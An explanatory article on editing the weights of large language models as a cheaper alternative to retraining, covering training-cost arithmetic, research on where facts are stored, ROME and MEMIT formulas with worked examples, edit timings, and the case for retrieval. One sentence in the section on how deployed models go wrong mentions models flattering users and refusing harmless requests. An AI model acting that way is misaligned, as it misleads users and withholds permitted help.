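# Editing large language models instead of retraining them: cost and energy as the motive

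## How a language model is trained and why its mistakes stay

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a trained language model's output on one fact or topic by altering a small part of the model instead of retraining it. Researchers have worked on methods for it since about 2020. The usual motive is cost. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the aim as keeping a model up to date without the computation needed to train a new one. How well cost justifies editing depends on how developers train these models and on what has gone wrong when a model gives a bad answer.

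### Training and use

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a prediction, it passes the tokens through many layers of arithmetic controlled by numbers called weights, or parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that editing researchers often use, has about eight billion weights in 32 layers. The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

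In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, style and a great deal of information about the world. It can then continue text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that receives a high score.

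Pretraining is usually much the larger stage. Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI has documented in unusual detail, shows the proportions. Its developers report in *Olmo 3* (2025) up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training took about 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), or less than one token in a hundred. (Token counts flatter post-training a little, because in reinforcement learning the model must also generate the text from which it learns.)

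Running a trained model to answer queries is called inference, and it does not ordinarily change the weights. A user who corrects a chatbot changes only the text of that conversation, so the next user still gets the old answer.

### Counting the operations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate how much arithmetic is needed to run and train a transformer, the design behind most current language models. In the forward pass, which processes a token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOPs) per token for inference. Training adds a backward pass, which works out from the error how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per token, or 6 × N × D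 for D tokens.

Take 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives the same number, but Meta may have used the rule to calculate it.

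Inference on the 8-billion-weight model takes 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token, so a question and answer of 500 tokens together need about 8 × 10^12. Divide one figure into the other and the pretraining run equals some 90 billion such exchanges. Anyone who proposed to repeat the run in order to fix a single wrong answer would be proposing that much computation for it. (What it comes to in dollars depends on the chips and on how busy the run keeps them.)

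A few conditions attach to the rule:

- N means the weights that are active for a given token. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that research group's model database, counts only those blocks.
- D counts repeats, so a developer who goes through the same text twice doubles it.
- Kaplan and colleagues left out the weights that turn tokens into numbers at the start, whereas the later "Chinchilla" study of scaling counted everything, a difference that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines.
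- They also dropped the part of the work that grows with the length of the text in view. For short inputs it hardly matters. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B it catches up with the 2N term at somewhere around 50,000 tokens, so very long prompts cost more than the rule suggests.

### Why a fact has no entry of its own

A language model has no row that someone can overwrite to correct a fact, as a database does, and researchers have spent years looking for the nearest equivalent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, describes a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that the feed-forward layers, blocks of the network that process each token's representation separately, work as key-value memories. A pattern in the incoming numbers acts as the key, and what the block adds in response is the value. Other researchers then found associations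 between subjects and facts in these blocks. If this account were complete, an editor would only have to find the right key and change its value, and much editing research starts from that idea.

One complication is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the features overlap and that a single neuron may help represent dozens or hundreds of them, though it notes that the theory may turn out to be wrong. Changing that neuron to alter one feature can disturb the others.

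In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B get from a name to a fact about the name's owner. They used 2,000 prompts for each model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They ran the same prompt with another name, Bill Gates, and copied the internal values from that run into chosen layers of the Merkel run. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. They replaced as many layers as they could in this way, which left a minimal path for each fact. The paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between the layers. For about 80% of the facts, at least one alternative path, longer and deeper in the network, also produced the right answer. Hochman and colleagues caution that the alternative paths work when a researcher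 forces the computation through them, but that it is unknown whether the model uses them in normal operation.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in Qwen2.5-7B, where many single neurons each respond consistently to one well-known person or place. When they reversed the signal of the "Obama" neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump barely changed. The same check succeeded for 131 of 200 names. They also replaced the name in the question with an X and switched on the matching neuron. For 63% of the questions the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer then appeared among its five most likely next tokens, compared with 2% when they used the wrong neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models they searched, and all the names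 were famous.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yona and colleagues found a point through which a model accesses facts about a person, and a model that loses this point loses many of those facts together. An editor could not use it to overwrite Obama's birthplace and leave everything else about him unchanged. Edits do often work, though, and Hochman and colleagues suggest that they succeed by intervening at a step the computation has to pass through, which need not be where the fact is stored.

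### How a deployed model goes wrong

Some errors come from the training data. Developers filter the text heavily, but trillions of tokens will still contain false statements, and a model trained to predict that text learns to reproduce some of them.

Other wrong answers were once correct but are now out of date. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end. Meta's data for Llama 3 ran to the end of 2023, so the Llama 3.1 models were already half a year behind when they came out in July 2024. The practical cutoff also varies by subject, depending on how much text about each subject the training data contain.

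The cause of invented answers, or hallucinations, is less obvious. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They start their explanation by noting that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid, minus terms that are small in cases like this one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little evidence of a date cannot classify it, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least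 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes training data with no errors, so a model fully retrained on perfectly corrected text would still make things up. This is a problem for any argument that treats full retraining as the proper cure and editing as the cheaper substitute. Guessing is avoidable in principle, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Post-training could teach models to answer this way more often, but according to Kalai and colleagues it mostly fails to, because developers tune their models towards tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On such a test, guessing never lowers the score. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds inference to the stages at which invented answers can arise.

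Unwanted behaviour is a different kind of fault because it often involves no false statement that someone could correct. A model may flatter its users, refuse harmless requests or comply with dangerous ones. Yao and colleagues included opinions and personality in what editing might change, but noted that researchers had hardly explored them.

A model can also be wrong to give a true answer. Models sometimes reproduce personal information from their training text, which the person concerned may want removed. Meta excluded web domains with large amounts of such information from Llama 3's training data, but filtering whole domains can miss a home address on an otherwise ordinary page.

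### The remedies

An operator with a faulty model has seven main options. In order of how deeply they reach into the model, they are:

1. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer and blocks or replaces it before the user sees it.
2. Changed instructions are new wording in the standing text that the operator places ahead of every conversation.
3. Retrieval looks up relevant text when a question arrives and places it in the model's input.
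4. A weight edit makes a small, targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour.
5. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a small, chosen data set.
6. Continued pretraining resumes pretraining on new text, starting from the existing weights.
7. A full retrain starts again from random weights on corrected data.

The first three leave the weights unchanged. Depth is only a rough guide to cost, since a filter or a retrieval system adds a little computation to every query, while a weight edit adds none once made.

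Researchers use "knowledge editing" more broadly than item 4 does. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, sort the methods into four families. Locate-then-edit methods find the weights associated with a fact and change them, and meta-learning methods train a second model to produce the change. The other two families leave the original weights unchanged and put the new knowledge into added components or an external memory. Using an external memory is similar to retrieval, so a paper that reports success for "knowledge editing" may be reporting success for the rival approach.

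### Four tests of an edit

In October 2022 Rishi Sunak replaced Liz Truss as British Prime Minister, while Jeremy Hunt stayed on as Chancellor. A model whose training data end just before that could be edited to name Sunak as Prime Minister. *Learning to Edit* (2024) uses this fact as an example, and with a rephrased question added, the example covers all four standard tests of an edit.

| Test | What it checks | Question | Passing answer |
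|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edit works | The current British Prime Minister is? | Rishi Sunak |
| Generalisation | It survives rephrasing | Who heads the government in Britain? | Rishi Sunak |
| Locality | Unrelated answers stay the same | Who is the British Chancellor? | Jeremy Hunt |
| Portability | Its consequences follow | Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Akshata Murty |

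Each score is the share of test questions that the edited model passes. Locality compares the model's answers with those it gave before the edit, not with the correct answers, so a model that named the wrong Chancellor before the edit passes by naming the same person afterwards.

Yao and colleagues added portability because the rephrased questions in earlier tests often changed little more than the wording. The test is fair only if the model already has the other fact needed for the inference, in this case that Sunak is married to Murty, so they checked for such knowledge when they built their questions. They also tried other names for the same subject, and reversed questions, such as which office Rishi Sunak holds. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an American example, in which a model with a newly edited President should also name the new President's party.

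An edited model can pass tests of factual knowledge and still write worse than before. Some repeat themselves or produce the new answer whenever the subject's name comes up, so *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) also measures fluency. Ren and colleagues add mathematics problems to test whether the model can still reason generally.

The results of editing depend heavily on how many edits the model has already had. In 2023, researchers usually made one edit, scored the model, and undid the edit before making the next. Sequential editing keeps each edit and applies the next on top of it. This is closer to what the operator of a live model would face, because earlier corrections have to keep working after later ones are made.

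## The case for editing the weights instead of retraining

The argument for editing networks to save computation predates today's chatbots. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) considered how an operator could fix a single mistake in a trained network, such as an image classifier or a translation program. One of their examples was a mistranslated sentence that can get a person arrested. They described two workarounds that practitioners already had. One was to add the misjudged example to the training data and retrain from scratch, which takes too much computation. The other was to override the network with a lookup table of known problem inputs. A table takes little computation, but it fails when the input changes slightly, because a photograph from another angle or a reworded question no longer matches the entry.

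Sinitsin and colleagues proposed quickly changing the network's own weights so that it gets the one example right and otherwise behaves as before. This is difficult because in most networks every prediction depends on all the weights, so correcting one prediction tends to change others. Their method, Editable Training, prepares the network for edits while it is still being trained. The training program repeatedly picks an image, assigns it a random label, and takes up to ten steps of gradient descent (the usual procedure of adjusting weights in the direction that reduces the error) to make the network predict that label. It then penalises the network if the edit failed or changed the network's predictions for other images. After many rounds, a few ordinary steps can correct a prediction without much effect on the network's other predictions.

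The smallest test of Editable Training made 1,000 separate edits to ResNet-18, a modest image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. After normal training, an edit with the best of six versions of gradient descent changed the error rate on test images by 1.77 percentage points on average. Adding a penalty for changing important weights lowered this to 1.24 points, but about 2% of the edits then failed. Editable Training lowered it to 0.86 points with no failed edits, and left the error rate itself at 6.3%. It also made training about 2.5 times slower. If a language model's training slowed by the same factor, preparing it for edits would cost more than training it normally and then retraining it once from scratch. The factor comes from a small image network and may not apply to language models. Most later researchers avoided the problem by looking for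 ways to edit models that had not been prepared for editing.

### The premises

Later papers kept the same opening argument. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, repeat both workarounds almost unchanged for language models. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write that retraining a large model "can be prohibitive" and cite a study of the carbon emissions from training. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, call retraining "prohibitively expensive and slow" and cite a paper on making models easier to adapt to new languages. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, also call it prohibitively expensive, and *Moir* (2026) calls it "computationally and environmentally prohibitive". *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) has a table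 that rates costs in words, with "High" for fine-tuning the full model and "Very Low" for ROME, a well-known editing method. None of these passages gives a figure for the cost or energy use of retraining.

The missing figure hardly matters when there is only one wrong answer to fix, because retraining costs so much more than editing that any reasonable estimate favors the edit. It matters much more to an operator who has ten thousand corrections to make or already plans to train a new model, since a single retraining run would cover all the corrections to the data.

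The case for editing assumes that the alternative is a full retrain, that an edit takes little computation, and that it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers often write the last two assumptions into the definition of editing. Sinitsin and colleagues call an editor practical only if it is reliable, local and efficient, and *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) defines an edit as one that satisfies the request with minimal supervision and computation, without retraining the full model. Definitions like these make efficiency and locality requirements, so whether a particular method counts as editing has to be tested.

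The premise that retraining is the alternative to editing has the least support. Gu and colleagues do more than most to defend it by arguing against the other options. Further training, they argue, suffers from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, and retrieved text can conflict with what the model already has in its weights. These objections concern quality and don't depend on the cost of retraining. That cost alone doesn't favor editing, since Jung and colleagues also start from the expense of retraining but propose a form of retrieval, which leaves the weights untouched. Retrieval has also improved since the lookup table of 2020. Current systems can match a question to a stored fact by meaning, so a change of wording no longer defeats them so easily.

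### Reasons other than cost

Several reasons for editing, including speed, would remain even if retraining were free. Huang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer in a live question-answering system keeps misleading new users until somebody fixes it, and that new mistakes keep turning up. Waiting for the next training run may delay a correction by months. They therefore argue for sequential editing, which repairs each error as it appears.

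Another is that a weight edit adds no work per query, since the edited matrix keeps its size. Gu and colleagues contrast this with methods that store edits in an external memory. Those must route each query through the memory, and they keep one entry per edit, so the memory grows in step with the number of corrections. (How much traffic a model needs before this saving outweighs the effort of editing is a separate calculation.)

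Editing is also useful to people who have a model's weights but could never have paid to train it. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen, but a hospital or small software firm that does so has no training run to repeat and usually no copy of the training data. Full retraining was never an option for these users, so they need an edit that fits on the hardware they have. Gu and colleagues report that their method can edit a model of seven billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and that they know of no other method that can. People who reach a model only through a company's interface cannot edit its weights at all. Yao and colleagues observed in 2023 that this was the case for outsiders using ChatGPT and GPT-4, who are left with instructions and added context.

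Editing can also add knowledge the model lacked. The *Mass-Editing* paper describes two demonstrations on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. In one, Meng and colleagues added the results of the American elections of 8 November 2022 for the House, the Senate and the governorships. The edited model gave the new answer every time for the edited statements and 94% of the time for rephrasings. In the other, they took 289 pairs of stars and constellations and raised the share the model knew from 53% to 86%. Even an amateur astronomy club that could not afford to commission a language model could make edits like these.

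### Finding the layer

Both demonstrations used a descendant of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME is a locate-then-edit method, and its locating step relies on an experiment they call causal tracing.

Researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the first run, they leave the model's computation unchanged and save all the internal values. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the saved values, at one token and one layer. If Seattle becomes more likely again, that value helps the model recall the fact.

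Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's state only in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention then moves the result to the end of the sentence.

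ROME chooses which layer to edit from averages, not by tracing each fact. Meng and colleagues edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for every fact, and they conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes the edited layer as fixed in advance for each model, with layer 6 the default in GPT-J. Users often skip the tracing altogether. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, for example, used the default layer from EasyEdit, a software library for editing. This saves users the cost of locating facts, but it fits poorly with the evidence that the path from a name to a fact varies from one fact to the next.

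### Writing the fact

A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. ROME changes only the second matrix, W. It treats W as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k, so that Wk = v. The key stands for the subject, and the value for what the layer contributes about it. The key is the whole list of numbers entering W, which has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL, whereas the earlier account treats each neuron as a separate memory.

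To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method goes through three steps:

1. **Compute the key.** The program feeds the model short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and reads off the numbers that enter W at the last token of the name. Their average is k. The random openings keep the key from depending on whatever came before the name.
2. **Find the value.** With all the weights frozen, the program searches for a vector that, if the layer put it out at that token, would make the model continue with "Paris". It does this by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps. A second term in the objective holds steady what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark moves to France without turning into a restaurant. The result is v.
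3. **Change the matrix.** The program replaces W with a new matrix that returns v for the key k and otherwise changes as little as possible.

The last step needs no search, because a formula gives the answer directly:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor v − Wk is the difference between what the layer should return for the subject and what it returns now. Multiplying the new matrix by k cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v. Many other matrices also return v for k. Of these, the formula gives the one that least changes the layer's outputs over a sample of Wikipedia, measured by the sum of squared changes. It does this through C, a square table computed from the same sample that summarises which keys occur in ordinary text and how strongly. The name "rank-one" refers to the correction, which is a single column multiplied by a single row.

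An edit can be worked out by hand for a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Let W be the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that in ordinary text the first input is much more active than the second. The subject's key is k = (1, 0.5), and the edit should make the layer return v = (1, 1.5).

- At present Wk = (1, 0.5), so the gap v − Wk is (0, 1).
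- Dividing each entry of k by the matching entry of C gives C⁻¹k = (0.25, 0.5).
- The denominator is 1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- The correction is the column (0, 1) times the row (0.25, 0.5), divided by 0.5, which is [[0, 0], [0.5, 1]].
- The new matrix is therefore [[1, 0], [0.5, 2]].

For the key, the second output is now 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, as required. The edit also changes the outputs for inputs that nobody meant to edit. The output for the common input (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), a shift of 0.5, while the output for the rarer input (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), a shift of 1. The formula has shifted the output less for the input that is more common in ordinary text. Without C, which would mean treating both inputs as equally common, the shifts would have been 0.8 for the common input and 0.4 for the rare one.

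The edit therefore affects other inputs too, except those with no component along C⁻¹k, such as (2, −1) here. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and most keys will have only a small component in the direction of any one edit. The method minimizes the average disturbance over a sample of text but does not eliminate it, and the small shifts can add up over many edits until they harm the model's other abilities.

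ROME worked well for single edits. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a set of false statements they built for the purpose. They used false statements because a model may already assign a fairly high probability to a true correction, which would make editing look easier than it is. Across 7,500 of these edits, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one essentially every time, and did so for 96% of rephrasings. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it still favored the old answer 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer implanted the new answers just as reliably, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist,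 Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

Even at this scale, ROME had weaknesses. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and models changed by a restrained form of fine-tuning. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. An edit also works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris would need a second edit to name it when asked what stands in Paris. Meng and colleagues say they intended ROME to help researchers understand how a model stores knowledge, not to be a practical method for large-scale training. They also suggest that it could reduce the energy used to correct errors, and people who argue for editing on grounds of cost took up that suggestion.

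### Thousands of facts at once

ROME insists on an exact result for one fact, which becomes a problem when there are thousands of facts and each calls for its own exact result. MEMIT, the method in the *Mass-Editing* paper, replaces the requirement with a compromise. It looks for the change to W that minimises the sum of two errors, one over the keys already in the layer and one over the new keys. The solution is

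Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the new keys side by side, and R holds the gap for each key. C₀ takes the place of C, scaled by a number λ that sets how much the old contents count.

In the two-input layer, with the same key and gap and with C₀ again having 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the correction is a third of ROME's. The side effects also shrink to a third, to 0.17 for the common input and 0.33 for the rare one. But the edit closes only a third of the gap, so the second output for the subject rises from 0.5 to 0.83 instead of 1.5. The choice of λ sets this trade-off. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that raising λ protected the model's other answers and its fluency, but fewer edits succeeded. They chose a λ of 15,000.

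MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, on the theory that many small changes should do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the internal state that the model should have at layer 8 for each subject, then works upwards from layer 3. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each layer, because changing one layer alters the input to the layers above it.

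After MEMIT edited 10,000 real facts from a standard question-answering set into GPT-J, the model correctly answered 97% of the edited questions and 90% of the rephrased ones. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it scored 21% and 20%, lower than the unedited model's score of about 26% on both.

The formulas depend on C having an inverse, and in some models it does not. When Yao and colleagues tried both methods on OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, using the same question-answering set, ROME's edits worked 22% of the time and MEMIT's worked 8% of the time. ROME's edits worked 99% of the time on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, so an operator cannot assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

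### Learned editors and added parts

A locate-then-edit method derives its correction from a theory of where facts are stored. A learned editor is a second, smaller network trained on many examples of edits, and it uses no such theory. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to change unrelated answers too, so the editor network takes the gradient, the adjustment that one step of ordinary fine-tuning would make, and turns it into an update that affects those answers less. The best-known learned editor, MEND, first breaks the gradient into simpler factors so that the editor network can remain small.

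Once trained, a learned editor is very fast, but it has learned to correct one particular model. Each edit changes the model slightly but not the editor, and Gu and colleagues attribute a gradual loss of quality to this growing mismatch. Huang and colleagues found that learned editors failed after several successive edits. Learned editors also require more setup, and more can go wrong. The *CounterMoral* study used a software library to run MEND, but dropped the method after poor results, which it attributes to a probable bug in the library.

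Gu and colleagues' own method, UltraEdit, combines techniques from both families. For each fact, it runs the model once forwards and once backwards and records the edited layer's input and the gradient. It rescales both using running averages over all the edits so far, then solves a least-squares problem much like MEMIT's. The rescaling replaces the table C, so no one has to compute it beforehand. After two million edits in sequence, Llama 3 8B gave the intended answer for 83% of them. Gu and colleagues checked the model's general abilities after 20,000 edits and found almost no change, but they did not repeat the check after two million.

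Other methods leave the existing weights unchanged and add something to the network. Huang and colleagues' Transformer-Patcher adds one neuron to the last feed-forward block for each mistake, or for each wrong token when the model is generating text. For an input q, the block's output changes from FFN(q) to FFN(q) + a·v, where v is the correction and a is how strongly the new neuron responds. Training pushes a up for the mistaken input and down towards zero for a stored sample of other inputs. If this works perfectly, the model's behaviour changes only on the mistaken input. In their tests, the patches corrected up to thousands of errors in small models, which kept nearly all their accuracy elsewhere. A related design keeps a separate, altered copy of a layer and switches to it when a query falls within a set distance of a stored edit. Both designs lose part of the advantage an edited matrix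 has over an external memory, because every correction adds something the model must evaluate or check for each query.

### What an edit costs

Two of the papers report how long several methods took to edit GPT-J. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Yao and colleagues made ten edits with each method on two older V100 cards. The times per edit below are the total times divided by the number of edits.

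| Method | Preparation, once per model | Seconds per edit, Meng and colleagues | Seconds per edit, Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Over 7 hours of training | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | None | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| MEMIT | Computing C₀ | 2.7 | 14 |
| ROME | Computing C | 4.4 | 15 |
| Transformer-Patcher | None | Not timed | 186 |

Times for the same method differ several-fold between columns because of the hardware and how much work a batch of 10,000 edits can share, but nothing in the table takes longer than about three minutes per edit. MEMIT could be faster still if it computed the target vectors in parallel instead of one after another.

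ROME's search for v takes up to 20 steps, each over about 20 short texts. At 15 tokens per text, that makes up to 6,000 token-passes. Each token-pass takes about 4N operations, where N is the number of weights, because the program works backwards through the network but does not compute a change for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the search takes roughly 2 × 10^14 operations, about as many as the model uses to answer two dozen questions. One pretraining run of 7.2 × 10^23 operations uses as many operations as more than three billion such edits.

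The preparation is larger, and papers on editing often overlook it. Before the first ROME or MEMIT edit to a new model, someone has to run ordinary text through the model to compute C. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original MEMIT procedure uses 44 million tokens for each edited layer. The ROME paper mentions only 100,000 key vectors, while the MEMIT paper mentions 100,000 text samples, which would match the 44 million figure if a sample averages 440 tokens. On a single A6000, Gupta and colleagues needed about 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama 2 7B.

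That is a long wait for someone with one card and one wrong answer, but it is tiny beside training. A forward pass takes 2N operations per token, so for 8 billion weights:

2 × (8 × 10^9) × (44 × 10^6) = 7 × 10^17 operations.

This is about a millionth of the 7.2 × 10^23 used for pretraining. If the software repeats the pass for each of five or six layers, as the timings suggest MEMIT's does, the total is five or six millionths.

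Gupta and colleagues then showed that nearly all of this preparation is unnecessary. The formula needs C to have an inverse, and a d-by-d matrix can have one once it is built from d independent keys. For GPT-J, d is 16,384, so the minimum is 16,384 tokens. That minimum gave poor edits, but twice as many tokens, about 32,000, gave results nearly identical to those from 44 million. GPT-2 XL behaved the same way. In both models, less than 0.1% of the original text was enough, which cut the preparation from hours to seconds. Llama 2 7B needed about ten times the minimum, or 0.25% of the original text, because many of its keys were nearly copies of one another. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum in general.

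They tested single edits and batches of up to 1,024. They did not test sequential editing or whether a smaller sample protects the model's other abilities less well. The second gap could matter because C is the only part of the formula that represents everything the edit should leave unchanged. *Moir* instead takes longer on this step, about two hours per model, to generate data meant to protect reasoning and programming ability.

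Editing a model, then, takes far less computation than retraining it. But the times Yao and colleagues published cover only the period from giving the program the fact to obtaining an edited model. Someone would still have to test that model before an operator could release it to users, and the tests would have to cover far more than the one answer that changed.

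## The case for keeping corrections outside the model

An operator can also write a correction as text and show it to the model whenever a question calls for it. Some researchers think factual corrections should work this way. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argue that nobody should rely on weight edits to keep a model's facts right, however well a particular method scores. Their paper is an opinion piece with no experiments, so the case rests on their reasoning and other people's results.

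### Too many facts to patch

Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, listed 107,323,022 items in October 2023, and Pinter and Elhadad conclude that there are more than 100 million notable facts in the world. The true number must be higher, because each item is a person, place or thing and usually has several facts attached. Many of these facts change all the time, and it is unclear which changes deserve an edit. Pinter and Elhadad ask whether a model should be edited when a population statistic shifts by 0.3% or when someone sets a new record in an obscure sport.

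An operator could edit only the facts that matter, but choosing those facts introduces a bias. Testing has a similar problem because researchers check a sample of other facts for damage after an edit. Little-known facts rarely make it into the sample, so an edit could damage them without anyone noticing.

Each new fact also implies others. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also identify Jack as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Research on older, rule-based systems showed that keeping a set of beliefs consistent can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Pinter and Elhadad infer that editing will at best get these implications roughly right.

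The argument from numbers is weaker than it was in 2023. Gu and colleagues have since made two million edits to one model, though that is still under 2% of Wikidata's items. The argument also applies to a hand-written list of corrections, since somebody has to write each entry. Text outside the model has a clear advantage only when other people already keep it up to date, as with an encyclopedia, a news archive or a company's own records. Even then, the text doesn't automatically include every fact that follows from a correction. It can include the sentence about Jack Depp's father but not one about his sister, and the model must then make the connection each time someone asks.

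### Trusting a model for facts

Pinter and Elhadad also worry that patching individual facts encourages people to treat the model as a reliable store of facts. If most people wrote that Los Angeles is the capital of California, a model trained to predict their text should write it too. The model can also contradict itself when asked the same question twice, because it usually picks each token partly at random. And some questions have no correct answer to edit in. They give the example of someone asking which government agency faked the moon landing, where a good answer has to challenge the question.

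Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a 2019 test of 51,000 facts in which the best model got 26.5% right, and current models can recall far more. Their point about rare facts has held up better. A model's ability to answer depends on how often the information appeared in its training data, and the later proof by Kalai and colleagues about birthdays gives a reason to expect errors on facts that appeared there only once.

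Defenders of editing reply that the need for it won't go away. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticizes how researchers have set up the editing problem but still calls editing a necessary research direction. Its reasons are that deployed models should be able to learn new facts and that people should be able to control what a model believes about a particular matter.

Pinter and Elhadad accept editing as a tool for studying how models work. For other purposes, they prefer approaches whose goals are easier to define and check. One is concept erasure, which removes a general attribute, such as gender, from the numbers a model uses to represent text. It can reduce bias but cannot update a fact such as who is Prime Minister. Another is attribution, which ties each generated statement to an identifiable source. For facts, they mainly recommend retrieval, because it separates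 the store of facts from the model's ability to use language.

### From a stored sentence to an answer

Jung and colleagues' LightEdit system shows how a stored correction reaches an answer, for example when the model still names Liz Truss as British Prime Minister.

1. The operator adds a sentence to the store, such as "Rishi Sunak is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom". A small network converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for sentences with similar meanings.
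2. A user asks who heads the government in Britain. The same network converts the question, and the program fetches the few stored sentences with the closest embeddings.
3. A second network reads the question alongside each fetched sentence and estimates how likely the sentence is to be relevant. The program discards any sentence that scores below 0.5.
4. The program adds the remaining sentences to the question and sends both to the language model. If none remain, the unedited model answers the question by itself.
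5. As the model begins its answer, the program lowers the score of the old answer's first token, here the start of "Liz Truss".

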